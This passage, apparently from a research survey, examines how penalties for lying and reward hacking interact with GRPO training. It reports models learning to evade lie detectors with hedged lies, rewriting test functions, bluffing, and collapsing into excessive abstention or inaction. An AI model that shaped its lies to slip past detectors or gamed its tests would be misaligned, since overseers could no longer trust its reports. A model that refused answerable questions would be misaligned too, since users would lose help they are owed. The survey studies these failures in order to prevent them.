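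Concentrating the audits worked better than choosing them at random. With the same penalty and 28% audit budget, Li and colleagues first checked the groups with the fewest passing answers, because an undetected hack gains most there. Hacking fell to 0.08%. On a second set of coding problems, this method failed when the budget was only 10%. A heavier penalty then reduced hacking to 2.0%, but it rose again to 10.2% within about 20 steps.

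Detection also varies between prompts, so an average rate can hide prompts where detection is poor. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines tests that distinguish right programs from wrong ones on average. Training against these tests did not make wrong programs more common overall. But close to half of the reward given in error went to programs with real bugs, concentrated on tasks that the researchers could identify in advance.

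Setting the incentive for honesty high enough for the worst prompt can create false answers elsewhere. Bottman and Oblomkov gave models a fixed reward for calling a program correct, which no test can prove, so a model could bluff by calling a buggy program correct. They gave a larger reward for calling a program buggy and supplying an input that made it fail. When the average reward for reporting a bug was three times the reward for bluffing, two models reported most of the bugs. But they called only 45% and 52% of the correct programs correct, down from 80% and 74% before training.

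### Lies that the detector misses

The most serious objection is that q may differ from one lie to another. A driver who parks illegally on the same street every day faces roughly the same risk of a fine each time. But a classifier or probe always gives a particular text the same score, so a detection rate of 60% may mean that the detector always flags 60% of the model's lies and never flags the other 40%.

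Suppose half of a model's lies are blunt denials, which the detector flags 95% of the time, and half are hedged denials, which it flags 25% of the time. The average detection rate q is 60%, so with g = 1 and f = 0.01, a weight of λ = 2 satisfies the inequality. But while a blunt denial gets 0.88 less reward on average than an honest answer, a hedged one gets 0.52 more. Training therefore makes blunt denials rarer and hedged ones more common. As the overall detection rate falls towards 25%, a weight chosen by measuring q on the starting model stops working.

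The inequality can be rearranged to show how far q can fall before lying pays:

q > f + g/λ

With g = 1 and f = 0.01, honesty pays only if the detection rate q stays above 51% at λ = 2 and above 11% at λ = 10. A heavier penalty therefore lets q fall further before lying pays. It has no effect on a lie that the detector never flags, which earns g more than honesty at any λ.

Cundy and Gleave (2025) acknowledge this about their own training scheme in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. They assign 2 points to an undetected lie, 1 to a truthful answer and −1 to a detected lie, so g is 1 and λ is 3. False flags carry no penalty because an expert reviews every flagged answer. Honesty should therefore earn more reward on average than lying whenever the detector flags more than a third of lies. Yet models trained with GRPO mostly lied when the detector's original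 detection rate was below about 70%. Training used a learned reward model instead of these exact scores, so the threshold may not match precisely, but a gap this large suggests that the original detection rate was a poor guide to how often the detector caught the lies the models ended up telling.

A trainer cannot count on the training data to reveal lies that the checker misses. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that what a trainer observes during ordinary training is generally not enough to detect the errors a checker accepts. The paper proposes adding audits that supply independent information about correctness. The correction works only if it outweighs the original reward's pressure towards errors.

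Despite this objection, a detector that occasionally misses lies at random can still work if every kind of lie the model can produce is caught often enough to earn less reward on average than honesty. Lying earns more when the model can find a kind of lie that the detector regularly misses. Random audits by a reliable checker give every lie the same chance of detection, whatever its wording, provided the checker can recognise it.

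### Keeping missed lies rare

A better detector lowers the required penalty and lets fewer lies go undetected. Accepting more false flags can have a similar effect. Cundy and Gleave's detector caught about 68% of lies at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and about 91% at a rate of 1%. For g = 1, the smallest effective weight falls from 1.47 to 1.11. Honest answers lose only about 0.01 on average at the 1% rate.

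A trainer can also retrain the detector on the model's latest lies, but someone first has to find the lies that the old detector missed, which takes expert labels or a stronger check. Cundy and Gleave recommend keeping a second detector that is not used in training, which can show when the first one has stopped working.

They also recommend strong KL regularisation towards an honest reference model, which limits undetected lies in a way that λ cannot. If training fully maximises the reward minus the KL penalty, it multiplies the odds of an undetected lie against an honest answer by e^(g/β), where β is the KL weight. Suppose the reference model writes one such lie for every 10,000 honest answers, and g is 1. The trained model then writes about 148 lies for every 10,000 honest answers at β = 0.2, and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. Real training runs usually stop short of the maximum, which gives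 some further protection. But a β large enough to prevent rare lies from becoming common also prevents useful changes. Cundy and Gleave doubt that developers of large reasoning models would accept such a β, because they use ever lower values.

Lowering the gain from lying reduces both detected and undetected lies. If an honest report of failure earned 0.5 instead of 0, g would fall from 1 to 0.5 and the required λ would halve. In the example with β = 0.1, undetected lies would fall from about 22,000 to 148 per 10,000 honest answers. But this would also weaken the incentive to solve the problem, since a solution would earn only 0.5 more than admitting failure.

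## Ways of combining the penalty with the task reward

The deterrence inequality assumes that the trainer subtracts the penalty from the task reward. A trainer can also multiply the two scores, replace the task reward when an answer is flagged, or keep the scores separate until a later step. This choice can matter as much as the size of λ. In the formulas below, T is the task reward and P is the penalty, which is 1 for flagged answers and 0 for others, unless the detector gives graded scores.

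### Subtracting, gating and overwriting

Subtraction gives each answer a total reward of T − λP. Gating, or "no honesty, no reward", gives it T × (1 − P), so a flagged answer gets zero reward. Overwriting replaces a flagged answer's task reward with a fixed negative value, −c. The table shows the totals for a task with a reward of 1 for passing, assuming the detector makes no mistakes.

| Answer | Subtraction (λ = 1.5) | Gating | Overwriting (c = 1) |
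|---|---|---|---|
| Honest success | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Honest failure | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lie that passes | −0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| Lie that fails | −1.5 | 0 | −1 |

When a fixed penalty λ is subtracted from the task reward, flagged lies are still ranked by how well they do the task. If every answer in a group is a flagged lie, they all lose the same λ. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on training models to write plans for other models to carry out, proves that a constant shared by the whole group has no effect on GRPO's advantages. The advantages then depend only on the task reward, so training reinforces the lies that pass the task.

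Gating avoids this, because all flagged lies earn 0. But an honest failure also earns 0, while a lie that would pass earns 1 − q on average, where q is the chance that the detector flags it. Unless detection is perfect, lying beats honest failure. If the model has a chance p of passing honestly, and the detector flags honest answers at a rate f, honesty pays only when

p > (1 − q) / (1 − f)

At q = 0.9 and f = 0.01, the model must be able to pass honestly about 10% of the time, and at q = 0.6, about 40% of the time. Gating therefore works on problems the model can often solve but fails on hard ones, and the trainer has no λ to raise to compensate.

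Gating also fails when task rewards can be negative. In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a doctoral thesis on agents that follow norms, Alcaraz (2026) points out that multiplying a negative reward by 0 raises it, so the agent gains by breaking the rule. Gating also penalizes two violations no more than one. Multiplying by a fraction for each violation would count them separately, but it would still bring a negative reward closer to zero. Multiplication works well, however, with a factor that is meant to go negative. In *Correct Is Not Enough*, the reward multiplies a plan's apparent quality by how much it helped the model that carried it out, so among plans that mislead that model, a polished one gets a lower reward than a clumsy one.

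*When Reward Hacking Rebounds* (Wu and Tang, 2026) compared subtractive and multiplicative penalties on two small language models that could rewrite the function testing their code. A program received a reward of 0.5 for compiling and 3 more for passing. The penalty depended on how strongly the model's internal states matched a "shortcut" pattern compared with the rest of the group, and it applied only to answers above the group's average. With the penalty strength set to 2 in both versions, Phi-4-mini rewrote the test function on 64.8% of problems under the subtractive penalty and 24.9% under the multiplicative one, compared with 99.9% under no penalty. For Llama-3.2-3B, the rates were 47.8%, 15.1% and 78.9%, respectively.

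Wu and Tang explain the result by saying that multiplication reduces the reward most for high-reward hacks and little for answers that earned little. Their formulas suggest that the penalty's strength matters at least as much. At strength 2, subtraction lowers the reward for a successful hack with z = 1 from 3.5 to 1.5, still above the 0.5 for an honest program that compiles but fails. Multiplication lowers it to about −1.6. At strength 1, where the multiplier can't turn a reward negative, the multiplicative version still left Phi-4-mini hacking on 84.0% of problems. The result is therefore weak evidence that multiplication is the better form. It also concerns test rewriting, and a similar pattern for deception tracked the hacking much less closely.

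Overwriting the total reward with a penalty suits faults that a program can check without error. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google DeepMind model to write solutions to mathematics problems and to criticise them. A value of −1 replaced the total reward whenever the model failed to format its hidden reasoning correctly, whereas a critique over the word limit only lost an amount proportional to the excess. Dishonesty detectors make errors, and when one wrongly flags a correct, honest answer, overwriting removes the answer's whole reward. Overwriting also gives a small exaggeration the same penalty as an invented result.

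Under the original GRPO, setting one answer's reward to a very negative fixed value has the same effect as subtracting a huge penalty from it. Either way, every other answer in the group gets a positive advantage. Li and colleagues show that these advantages all approach the same value, about +0.35 in a group of eight, so training hardly distinguishes honest successes from honest failures.

### What GRPO does to the penalty weight

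GRPO's division by the standard deviation can cancel λ. Suppose all eight answers in a group pass and earn 1, and the detector flags four of them. The flagged answers then have a reward of 1 − λ, and the group's mean is 1 − λ/2. Every reward is λ/2 from the mean, so the standard deviation is λ/2. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the flagged answers an advantage of −1 and the others +1, whatever λ is. Dr. GRPO, which leaves out the division, gives −λ/2 and +λ/2.

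Now suppose that four answers are flagged lies that pass, earning 1 − λ, and four are honest failures, earning 0. The mean reward is (1 − λ)/2 and the standard deviation is |1 − λ|/2, so each lie has an advantage of +1 when λ is below 1 and −1 when λ is above 1. When λ is exactly 1, all eight rewards equal 0 and the group has no effect on training.

| λ | Flagged answers when all pass: GRPO | Same group: Dr. GRPO | Lies against honest failures: GRPO | Same group: Dr. GRPO |
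|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1 | −0.05 | +1 | +0.45 |
| 0.9 | −1 | −0.45 | +1 | +0.05 |
| 1.1 | −1 | −0.55 | −1 | −0.05 |
| 3 | −1 | −1.5 | −1 | −1 |

Under the original GRPO, λ affects the advantages in these groups only by determining which answers get the higher reward, while under Dr. GRPO it also affects the size of the advantages. Raising λ from 1.1 to 3 to discourage lying more strongly therefore changes nothing in the GRPO columns. Bottman and Oblomkov note that the advantages in any group with only two reward values depend on how many answers received each value. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two answers per group, dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference between the rewards. The advantages do change with λ in a group with three different rewards, such as one that also contains an honest success.

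Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies noise in a graded detector. If eight honest answers all pass and the detector scores four of them 0.02 and four 0.03, the penalty gives the first four an advantage of +1 and the others −1, as if those others had lied. Something similar happens near λ = 1 in the group of lies and honest failures, because the gain from lying and the penalty almost cancel. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) describes this problem more generally. When two rewards pull in opposite directions, their sum may hardly vary, and dividing by its small standard deviation turns noise into large advantages. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that removing the division improved results with a noisy learned reward and made little difference with a sparse, exact one. A penalty from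 a dishonesty classifier resembles the noisy learned reward.

The division can also shift the confidence threshold for answering. Suppose seven of eight sampled answers abstain, earning 0, and one attempts the question, earning 1 if it is right and −λ if it is wrong. After the division, a right attempt and a wrong one have advantages of equal size and opposite sign. Training then favours answering whenever the chance of being right is above one half, even if the trainer chose λ = 3 to set the threshold at 0.75. Bottman and Oblomkov, who credit this result to He and colleagues (2026), leave out the division in their own training.

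*AlphaBet* (2026) tests how the division affects honest reports of confidence. It trains a language model to forecast events, using two scoring rules under which a forecaster scores best, on average, by stating the probability it actually holds. In pairs of runs that differed only in whether they used the division, the runs with it produced probabilities that were too extreme and scored worse under both rules. The share of questions on which the model's top choice was correct stayed about the same, so an accuracy test alone would not have revealed the problem.

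*REI* (2026), a paper on training models to generate ideas, proposes multiplying the penalty by the standard deviation of the group's task rewards before subtracting it. The penalty then has the same relative strength whether passing earns a reward of 1 or 100. But when every answer in a group passes, that standard deviation is zero, so the penalty disappears.

### Normalising the two scores separately

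The trainer can instead compute one advantage from the task rewards and another from the penalty terms, and combine them afterwards:

A = A_task − λ × A_penalty

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), from NVIDIA, proposes this for any set of rewards, followed by a rescaling across the whole training batch. In the group where all eight answers pass, A_task is zero and the flagged answers get −λ before the rescaling. In the group of lies and honest failures, the lies get 1 − λ, so the size of λ matters again in both groups.

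Liu and colleagues start from the observation that GRPO loses information by adding rewards together before normalising them. Suppose there are two answers and two yes-or-no rewards, and one answer earns neither reward. The other answer then gets the same advantage whether it earns one reward or both. Normalising each reward separately doubles its advantage when it earns both. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captions, makes the related point that GRPO can't distinguish answers whose weighted totals are equal. At λ = 1, a flagged lie that passes and an honest failure both total 0, so GRPO treats them the same.

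In the GDPO experiments, separate normalisation did better than GRPO on tool use, mathematics and coding, with gains of up to 6.3% on a competition mathematics test. On the tool-use task, which Liu and colleagues ran five times, dropping the standard deviation from ordinary GRPO gave similar gains in correctness, but the model failed to learn the required format. The rewards covered correctness, format, length and bugs, but not honesty, and lie detectors are far less reliable than format checks.

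Separate normalisation has a weakness of its own, since the price of a lie now varies from group to group. A flagged lie that passes ranks below an honest failure only if

λ > s_P / s_T

where s_P and s_T are the standard deviations of the penalty terms and the task rewards in that group. Take four flagged lies, only one of which passes, and four honest failures. Here s_P is 0.5 and s_T about 0.33, so λ must exceed about 1.5, whereas under plain subtraction anything above 1 puts the lie below the honest failures. When few answers pass, s_T is small and a pass counts for more, and this is typical of the hard problems on which lying is most tempting. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), a study of agents for caregivers, raises the same concern about safety. A run with a goal reward of 8 and a safety violation could have a higher advantage than a safe run with a goal reward of 5.

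Liu and colleagues also found that weighting the rewards often fails when one objective is much easier than another, because the model optimizes the easier one whatever the weights. They had more success giving the easier reward only when the harder one reached a threshold. Applying this directly to honesty could discourage the model from admitting failure. Admitting failure is usually easier than solving the problem, so the model would get the honesty reward only when it had also solved the problem, and would get nothing for admitting that it hadn't.

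### Penalising single actions

A separate penalty channel lets a trainer penalize only the action that broke a rule instead of the whole answer. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) does this for agents that carry out multi-step tasks. Its examples come from Pine AI, Li's employer, whose agent makes phone calls and handles customer service for its users. For example, phoning someone outside business hours may well resolve a dispute faster, so a reward for the outcome alone encourages the call even if it breaks a rule.

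A program checks each action as the agent takes it. A violation puts a penalty of −λ on the tokens of that action, and a required step, such as checking a file before changing it, gets a bonus of +β (β here is not the KL weight). The task reward still applies to the entire run. A penalty on the whole run would also make its correct steps less likely. Penalizing lies this way would require a detector that marks the false sentence, and step-level penalties on reasoning are an attempt at this.

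Li and Shi explain when such a penalty can teach the model anything by splitting the variance of the rewards in a group. Written for a subtracted penalty, their formula is

Var(T − λP) = Var(T) + λ²Var(P) − 2λCov(T, P)

where the covariance Cov(T, P) is positive when violating answers tend to earn more. If every answer passes, or every answer fails, then Var(T) and Cov(T, P) are zero, and the only signal left is the penalty's λ²Var(P), provided that some answers violate the rule and others don't. In the group of lies and honest failures, T and P are equal for every answer, so the total is (1 − λ)²Var(T), which is zero at λ = 1.

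The paper gives four rules for designing a penalty:

1. Penalise a specific action that a program can verify, and never a lack of progress.
2. Keep the task reward as the main reason to act.
3. Pair each penalty with a credit for the action that complies with the rule.
4. Make sure the model sometimes produces the compliant action, if necessary by adding scripted examples, and choose a target that is hard to game.

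For the most realistic test, Li and Shi used TerminalBench, a benchmark in which an agent works by running shell commands, and penalised destructive commands such as deleting files or dropping a database. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model five times with each reward.

| | Task reward and penalty | Task reward only |
|---|---|---|
| Violations per episode | 0.66 ± 0.63 | 3.71 ± 0.52 |
| Task success | 0.097 ± 0.060 | 0.122 ± 0.076 |
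| Productive actions per episode | about 13 | about 4 |

The fall in violations is large compared with the variation between runs. The difference in task success is within that variation, but both models failed about nine tasks in ten, so the test can't show how much the penalty would reduce a capable agent's success. The experiment penalised rule violations, not lies, and a program can recognise a deletion command far more reliably than a false claim. According to the paper's acknowledgements, a coding agent ran the experiments and wrote the paper under the researchers' direction, which makes independent replication more desirable.

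### When the penalty is the only signal

If the total reward is only a penalty, −λP, the highest possible score is 0, and a model that does nothing always gets it. Li and Shi call this the inaction trap. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model to prove theorems with a penalty for each step that the proof checker rejected and no other reward. Its success rate fell to essentially zero in all three runs. After they added a credit for progress, two of three runs still collapsed and one reached perfect success. Three reward schemes without a penalty did not collapse in any run.

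Even when the formula includes a task reward, the penalty alone determines the advantages in any group where every answer fails. A model that begins training on problems it can't solve therefore trains mostly on the penalty until it starts solving them. An honesty penalty would then favour answers that claim little, and the safest of those is an empty reply. A credit for accurately reporting failure, in line with the third design rule, would give the model an incentive to do that instead.

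Penalties based on the wrong rules can cause the same collapse. On a benchmark of airline customer service, Li and Shi penalised breaches of generic rules, including one to confirm before acting, and the agent stopped taking the actions that required confirmation. Rules drawn from the airline's policy, such as looking up a reservation before changing it, removed this harm but did no better on average than the task reward alone.

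The fourth design rule is the hardest to satisfy for honesty, where the detector is often another model. Li and Shi replaced their rule-checking program with the model's own judgement of whether it had complied. This judge caught every violation, but about 6% of its flags were wrong. The agent committed 0.38 violations per episode and completed 33% of tasks on average with the program, compared with 0.94 violations and no completed tasks with the judge. A frozen copy of the judge did equally badly, so Li and Shi blame the false flags rather than changes in the judge during training. There were only three runs, and the success rate with the program varied enormously between them. Still, if so few false flags can ruin training, most available lie detectors are too inaccurate for this use.

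### Limiting the rate of dishonesty

Instead of putting a price on each lie, the trainer can set a limit d on how often the model lies and maximise the task reward within it:

maximise average T, subject to average P ≤ d

Algorithms that enforce a limit d on the average penalty usually adjust the penalty weight λ during training, so the trainer chooses d and doesn't have to estimate the gain from lying. Because the limit applies only to the average, the model can concentrate its lies on the prompts where lying raises the task reward most. If lies on those prompts also do the most harm, a low overall rate of lying gives little protection.

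The limit also applies to flags and not to lies. If a share x of answers are lies, the detector flags qx + f(1 − x) of all answers, so a flag rate of d corresponds to a true rate of

x = (d − f) / (q − f)

If the limit on the measured rate is d = 2%, the false positive rate is f = 1% and the detector catches q = 60% of lies, the model can lie in 1.7% of its answers without breaking the limit. If training shifts the model towards lies that the detector catches only 25% of the time, the true rate can rise to 4.2% while the measured rate stays at 2%. If the false positive rate is higher than d, even a model that never lies breaks the limit, and it can comply only by giving fewer of the kinds of answers that the detector wrongly flags.

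### Strict priority for honesty

Under strict priority, the agent cannot trade honesty for task reward. It first finds the options with the fewest expected violations, then chooses the one with the highest task reward among them. Alcaraz favours this rule, arguing that a subtracted penalty cannot guarantee honesty when the task reward is unbounded. For any finite λ, some task reward may be large enough to outweigh the penalty, and an agent that maximises the total will then commit the violation. Alcaraz compares this to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite gain outweighs any finite loss.

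In one of the thesis's examples, an autonomous taxi's customer is waiting where stopping is illegal. The taxi estimates its future reward and its future violations separately. Stopping at once has an expected reward of 100 with one violation. Driving to a nearby parking space has an expected reward of 60 with no violations at the speed limit, or 80 with one violation if the taxi speeds. Strict priority rules out both illegal options, so the taxi drives to the parking space at the speed limit. Subtracting λ per violation from the reward gives the same result if λ exceeds 40, but if the expected reward for stopping at once were 1,000, λ would have to exceed 940.

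The argument holds for rewards without a ceiling, such as the value of the sales a model makes or the number of people it persuades. It is much weaker when passing a test earns at most 1, because a finite λ can outweigh every possible gain, provided the detector flags lies sufficiently more often than honest answers. A trainer could also cap the task reward. Strict priority is no better than subtraction at preventing lies that the detector never flags, since it counts them as zero violations.

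The drawback of strict priority is that the smallest difference in expected violations outweighs any difference in usefulness. In another of Alcaraz's examples, an agent can earn 10 with no violations, 15 with an expected 0.2 violations, or 20 with one. Strict priority always picks 10. A tiny error in the estimates, such as 0.998 instead of 0.999, can also make it pick the wrong option. With a graded lie detector, an answer scoring 0.031 would beat a far more useful one scoring 0.032, and, as in the inaction trap, an empty reply might beat both.

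Alcaraz softens the rule by adding a tolerance δ, so that the agent considers every option whose expected number of violations is within δ of the lowest. With δ = 0.3, it picks the option that earns 15. The agent can again accept extra expected violations for a higher reward, but only up to δ, however large the reward.

Alcaraz tested both versions on a simulated taxi in a ten-by-ten grid, with rules about speeding, stopping and driving on the pavement. The taxi agent is a much simpler learner than a language model. The strict agent earned 77 of a possible 79 points without a violation. On a map with a short cut across the pavement, it took the legal route, while an agent with a tolerance of one violation took the short cut. The rules allowed speeding in the evening if the taxi had a passenger and was running late. In a variant where waiting before the pick-up did not reduce the reward, the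 agent got around the speed limit by waiting until evening to collect its passenger.

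## Penalising wrong answers while allowing "I don't know"

A trainer who penalises false statements can give "I don't know" neither the reward for a right answer nor the penalty for a wrong one. Whether this makes a model more honest depends on why it abstains, because "I don't know" is itself a false statement when the model knows the answer.

### Why a right-or-wrong reward teaches guessing

Kalai and colleagues point out that a right-or-wrong reward favours guessing, because "I don't know" earns no more than a wrong answer. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) argues that this reward discourages declining to answer on every kind of training question. It cites results from AbstentionBench, a benchmark of questions that a model should often decline to answer. Training for reasoning worsened abstention on this benchmark by 24% on average, though that average covers only two pairs of models.

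*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares two rewards. Both give +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, but the two-valued reward also gives −1 for abstaining, while the three-valued reward gives 0. The three-valued reward is the abstention rule with λ = 1, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the model has a better than even chance of being right.

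The table works out the GRPO advantages for three groups of eight answers.

| Group | Reward | Right | Wrong | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 wrong, 2 abstentions | Two-valued | – | 0 | 0 |
| | Three-valued | – | −0.58 | +1.73 |
| 1 right, 5 wrong, 2 abstentions | Two-valued | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| | Three-valued | +2.12 | −0.71 | +0.71 |
| 4 right, 2 wrong, 2 abstentions | Two-valued | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
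| | Three-valued | +0.90 | −1.51 | −0.30 |

Under the two-valued reward, an abstention never has a positive advantage. Its advantage is zero when every attempt in the group fails, and otherwise it is negative, the same as for a wrong answer. Under the three-valued reward, training reinforces abstention whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones in the group. Wei, Yang and colleagues classify every group with a right answer as discouraging abstention, but the middle group in the table is a counterexample.

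### What TruthRL achieved

Wei, Yang and colleagues trained two main models, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions. They tested both on CRAG and three other question-answering benchmarks: NaturalQuestions, which mostly asks for single facts, and HotpotQA and MuSiQue, which require combining several. They ran each test with retrieval, where the prompt included documents found by a search, and without it, where the model had to rely on memory. A larger language model judged the answers against reference answers. The paper calls every wrong answer a hallucination, whatever the cause.

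The headline result is for Llama3.1-8B on CRAG with retrieval.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Two-valued reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Three-valued reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

Allowing abstention does not explain the rise in accuracy from 48.8% to 56.6%, since the two-valued reward raised accuracy further. The model trained with the three-valued reward gave 3.7 points fewer right answers and 20.1 points fewer wrong ones than the model trained with the two-valued reward. On balance, about 16% of its extra abstentions replaced right answers, compared with about 60% if it had abstained at random. This is only a rough guide because the two models were trained separately, but it suggests that the model abstained mainly where it would have been wrong.

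This is one of the more favourable rows. Compared with the untrained model, wrong answers fell in all 16 combinations of model, benchmark and retrieval setting, but accuracy also fell in 10, including all eight without retrieval. Accuracy was lower than under the two-valued reward in every combination.

### When abstention becomes excessive

Accuracy fell most clearly for Qwen2.5-7B on MuSiQue without retrieval, from 7.9% to 3.6%. Wrong answers fell from 76.7% to 5.3%, and abstentions rose from about 15% of questions to about 91%. The same model trained with the two-valued reward answered 13.2% of questions correctly.

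This much abstention is hard to call excessive by the standard of the reward. Before training, the model got only 9% of its attempts right, far below the 50% at which answering earns as much reward on average as abstaining. After training it got 40% right, so it was still answering slightly too often. The paper's main score, accuracy minus the share of wrong answers, rose from −68.8 to −1.7, while a model that always abstained would score 0. The trained model gave about 17 fewer wrong answers for every right answer it lost. Someone who will check the answers anyway might still prefer the old model, because a wrong suggestion does them little harm.

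R-Tuning, a rival method, led to more excessive abstention. It fine-tunes a model to say "I don't know" to questions it failed to answer correctly in 256 attempts. After R-Tuning on CRAG, Llama3.1-8B abstained on 91.3% of the school mathematics problems in another benchmark, GSM8K, and the share it solved fell from 83.0% to 2.4%. When trained with TruthRL instead, it abstained on 2.7% and solved 84.6%, so TruthRL did not simply make the model reluctant to answer everything.

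Wei, Yang and colleagues chose a set of hard CRAG questions that almost no method answered correctly. The TruthRL model abstained on 84.5% of them and was wrong on 15.5%, while the other models were wrong far more often. This is weaker evidence of good judgement than it looks, because a model that abstained on every question would get a perfect result.

#### Changing the reward for abstaining

The reward for abstaining need not be 0, and *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) treats it as a setting to tune. Wei, Yang and colleagues tried three values on Llama3.1-8B with retrieval. If the reward is 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and r for abstaining, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the chance of being right exceeds (1 + r)/2.

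| Abstention reward | Threshold for answering | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 30.8 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 |
| +0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 34.7 |

Raising the reward for abstaining from −0.5 to 0 cut wrong answers by 7.5 points and right answers by only 1.1. Raising it from 0 to +0.5 cut wrong answers by 3.6 points and right answers by 6.1. Wei, Yang and colleagues conclude that 0 is the best balance, but their score also counts an abstention as 0, which favours the model trained with that reward. If an abstention were worth half a right answer, the model trained with +0.5 would come first, at 51.6 against 49.2.

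They also tried giving +1 for abstaining on questions that the model had failed in all 256 attempts before training. This helped the two-valued reward, but it lowered the three-valued reward's score on CRAG from 37.2 to 32.7. They suggest that the labels went out of date as the model learned.

The choice of checker mattered more than any of these values. When a fixed rule replaced the language model that judged answers during training, the model abstained on about 96% of questions and got almost none right. A strict rule can reject right answers that are worded differently from the reference. If it rejects half of all right answers, even a model that is always right gets an average reward of 0 for answering, the same as for abstaining.

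#### Abstaining often and abstaining well

A model can also give fewer wrong answers by abstaining at random, so a low error rate is not evidence of good judgement. In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared methods at the same *coverage*, the share of questions answered. They re-ran TruthRL training on three models and tested the results on three sets of factual questions without retrieval. They compared each trained model with its original version, withholding the original's least confident answers until both answered the same number of questions.

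The original models would have got 84.3% of the questions on which TruthRL models abstained wrong. When a filter withheld the original models' answers based on average token probability, 59.5% of the withheld answers were wrong. With a filter based on *semantic entropy*, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings vary, the figure was 84.6%. TruthRL therefore teaches a model to abstain selectively, but the semantic-entropy filter is about as selective without that training. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from answering more questions correctly.

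Zhang and colleagues then trained models for accuracy alone and added a filter that reads the model's internal states. When both methods answered the same share of questions, the error rate on answered questions averaged 1.5 points lower with the filter than with TruthRL, though TruthRL did better in 10 of 27 comparisons. Developers can also adjust the filter's cut-off later to change the share of questions answered.

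TruthRL gave much less control in these tests. Changing the abstention reward from −0.5 to +0.5 moved coverage by less than 5 points in eight of nine settings. In the ninth, coverage rose from 38% to 46%, although a higher reward for abstaining should have lowered it. In the original paper's test, which used retrieval, the same change raised abstention by 18 points. The abstention reward may have a larger effect when the model has documents to work from, but neither paper tests this.

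#### Collapse into silence

A penalty can also stop a model from answering questions it could get right. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows how this happens when the training questions are so hard that answering all of them loses reward on average. Training then makes the model less likely to answer even easy questions, because it uses many of the same parameters for every question. Update size is proportional to s(1 − s), where s is the probability of answering. As s approaches 0, the updates that would restore answering almost disappear. The KL penalty's pull towards the reference model shrinks by the same factor, so it doesn't restore answering either.

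Che and colleagues tested this by training a small Qwen model on a mixture of easy and hard questions. In all three runs, the model's median probability of answering 500 easy questions not used in training fell from about 1 to below 0.01 within ten updates. When forced to answer, the model still got 94–97% right. In three control runs that removed only the reward signal from the hard questions, the probability stayed at 1. A larger model's probability of answering also collapsed, and recovered only after more than 6,000 updates.

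The average reward rises towards 0 during such a collapse, so the training curve looks like progress. In GRPO, a group of only abstentions provides no signal to reverse the collapse. *KARL* (2026) reports that fixed three-valued rewards often lead to this outcome. Bottman and Oblomkov found that a model trained with a large penalty abstained on problems it had always solved before.

Che and colleagues forced the model to choose between answering and refusing with its first token, and built the question mixture to meet the conditions for collapse. They suggest that TruthRL avoided collapse because its training data, helped by retrieval, may not have met those conditions. Their results therefore show that collapse is possible, but not how common it is in ordinary training.

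### Adjusting for difficulty with TIAR

*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) varies the incentive to abstain according to how many of the sampled answers are right. For each question, it calculates p̂, the share of non-abstaining samples that are right. It then adds w(1 − 2p̂) to the advantage of each abstention, where w sets the strength. At w = 1, this adds 1 if every answer is wrong, 0 if half are right, and −1 if all are right. Samples that agree on a wrong answer therefore encourage abstention as strongly as samples that give different wrong answers.

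They add this amount after GRPO calculates the advantages. In the group with one right answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions, p̂ is 1/6, so each abstention's advantage rises from +0.71 to +1.37 and the right answer keeps its +2.12. Adding the same bonus to the reward would raise the group's mean and cut the right answer's advantage to +1.54. Pan, Zhao and colleagues tried this version, and its accuracy was 0.76 points lower than TruthRL's.

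TruthRL encourages abstention when wrong answers outnumber right ones and discourages it when they don't. The TIAR paper presents its method as a replacement for this fixed threshold of one half, but TIAR's adjustment always has the same sign as TruthRL's incentive, so it strengthens the incentive without moving the threshold. The adjustment also has no effect on a group in which every answer is an abstention, because there are no attempts to count.

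TIAR showed little improvement over TruthRL. The main measure is abstention F1, which combines the share of abstentions that were justified with the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained. With Llama3.1-8B, TIAR scored higher than TruthRL on 17 of 31 AbstentionBench datasets. If each comparison were a coin toss, a result at least that good would occur about 36% of the time. TIAR's average accuracy was 72.6%, compared with 72.7% for TruthRL.

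According to the abstract, TIAR has the best F1 in five of six categories, but the detailed results don't support this. Among the methods compared on one dataset per category, TIAR came first outright in one category with Llama and in two with Qwen3-8B, and tied for first in one more with each model. Each method had one training run of 20 steps. A strength of w = 0.3 did worse than both 0 and 0.5, possibly because of variation between runs.

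### Scoring stated confidence

Abstention gives a model only two choices, and a doubtful answer can still be useful if the model says how doubtful it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train a model to give an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward is

R = z − (q − z)²

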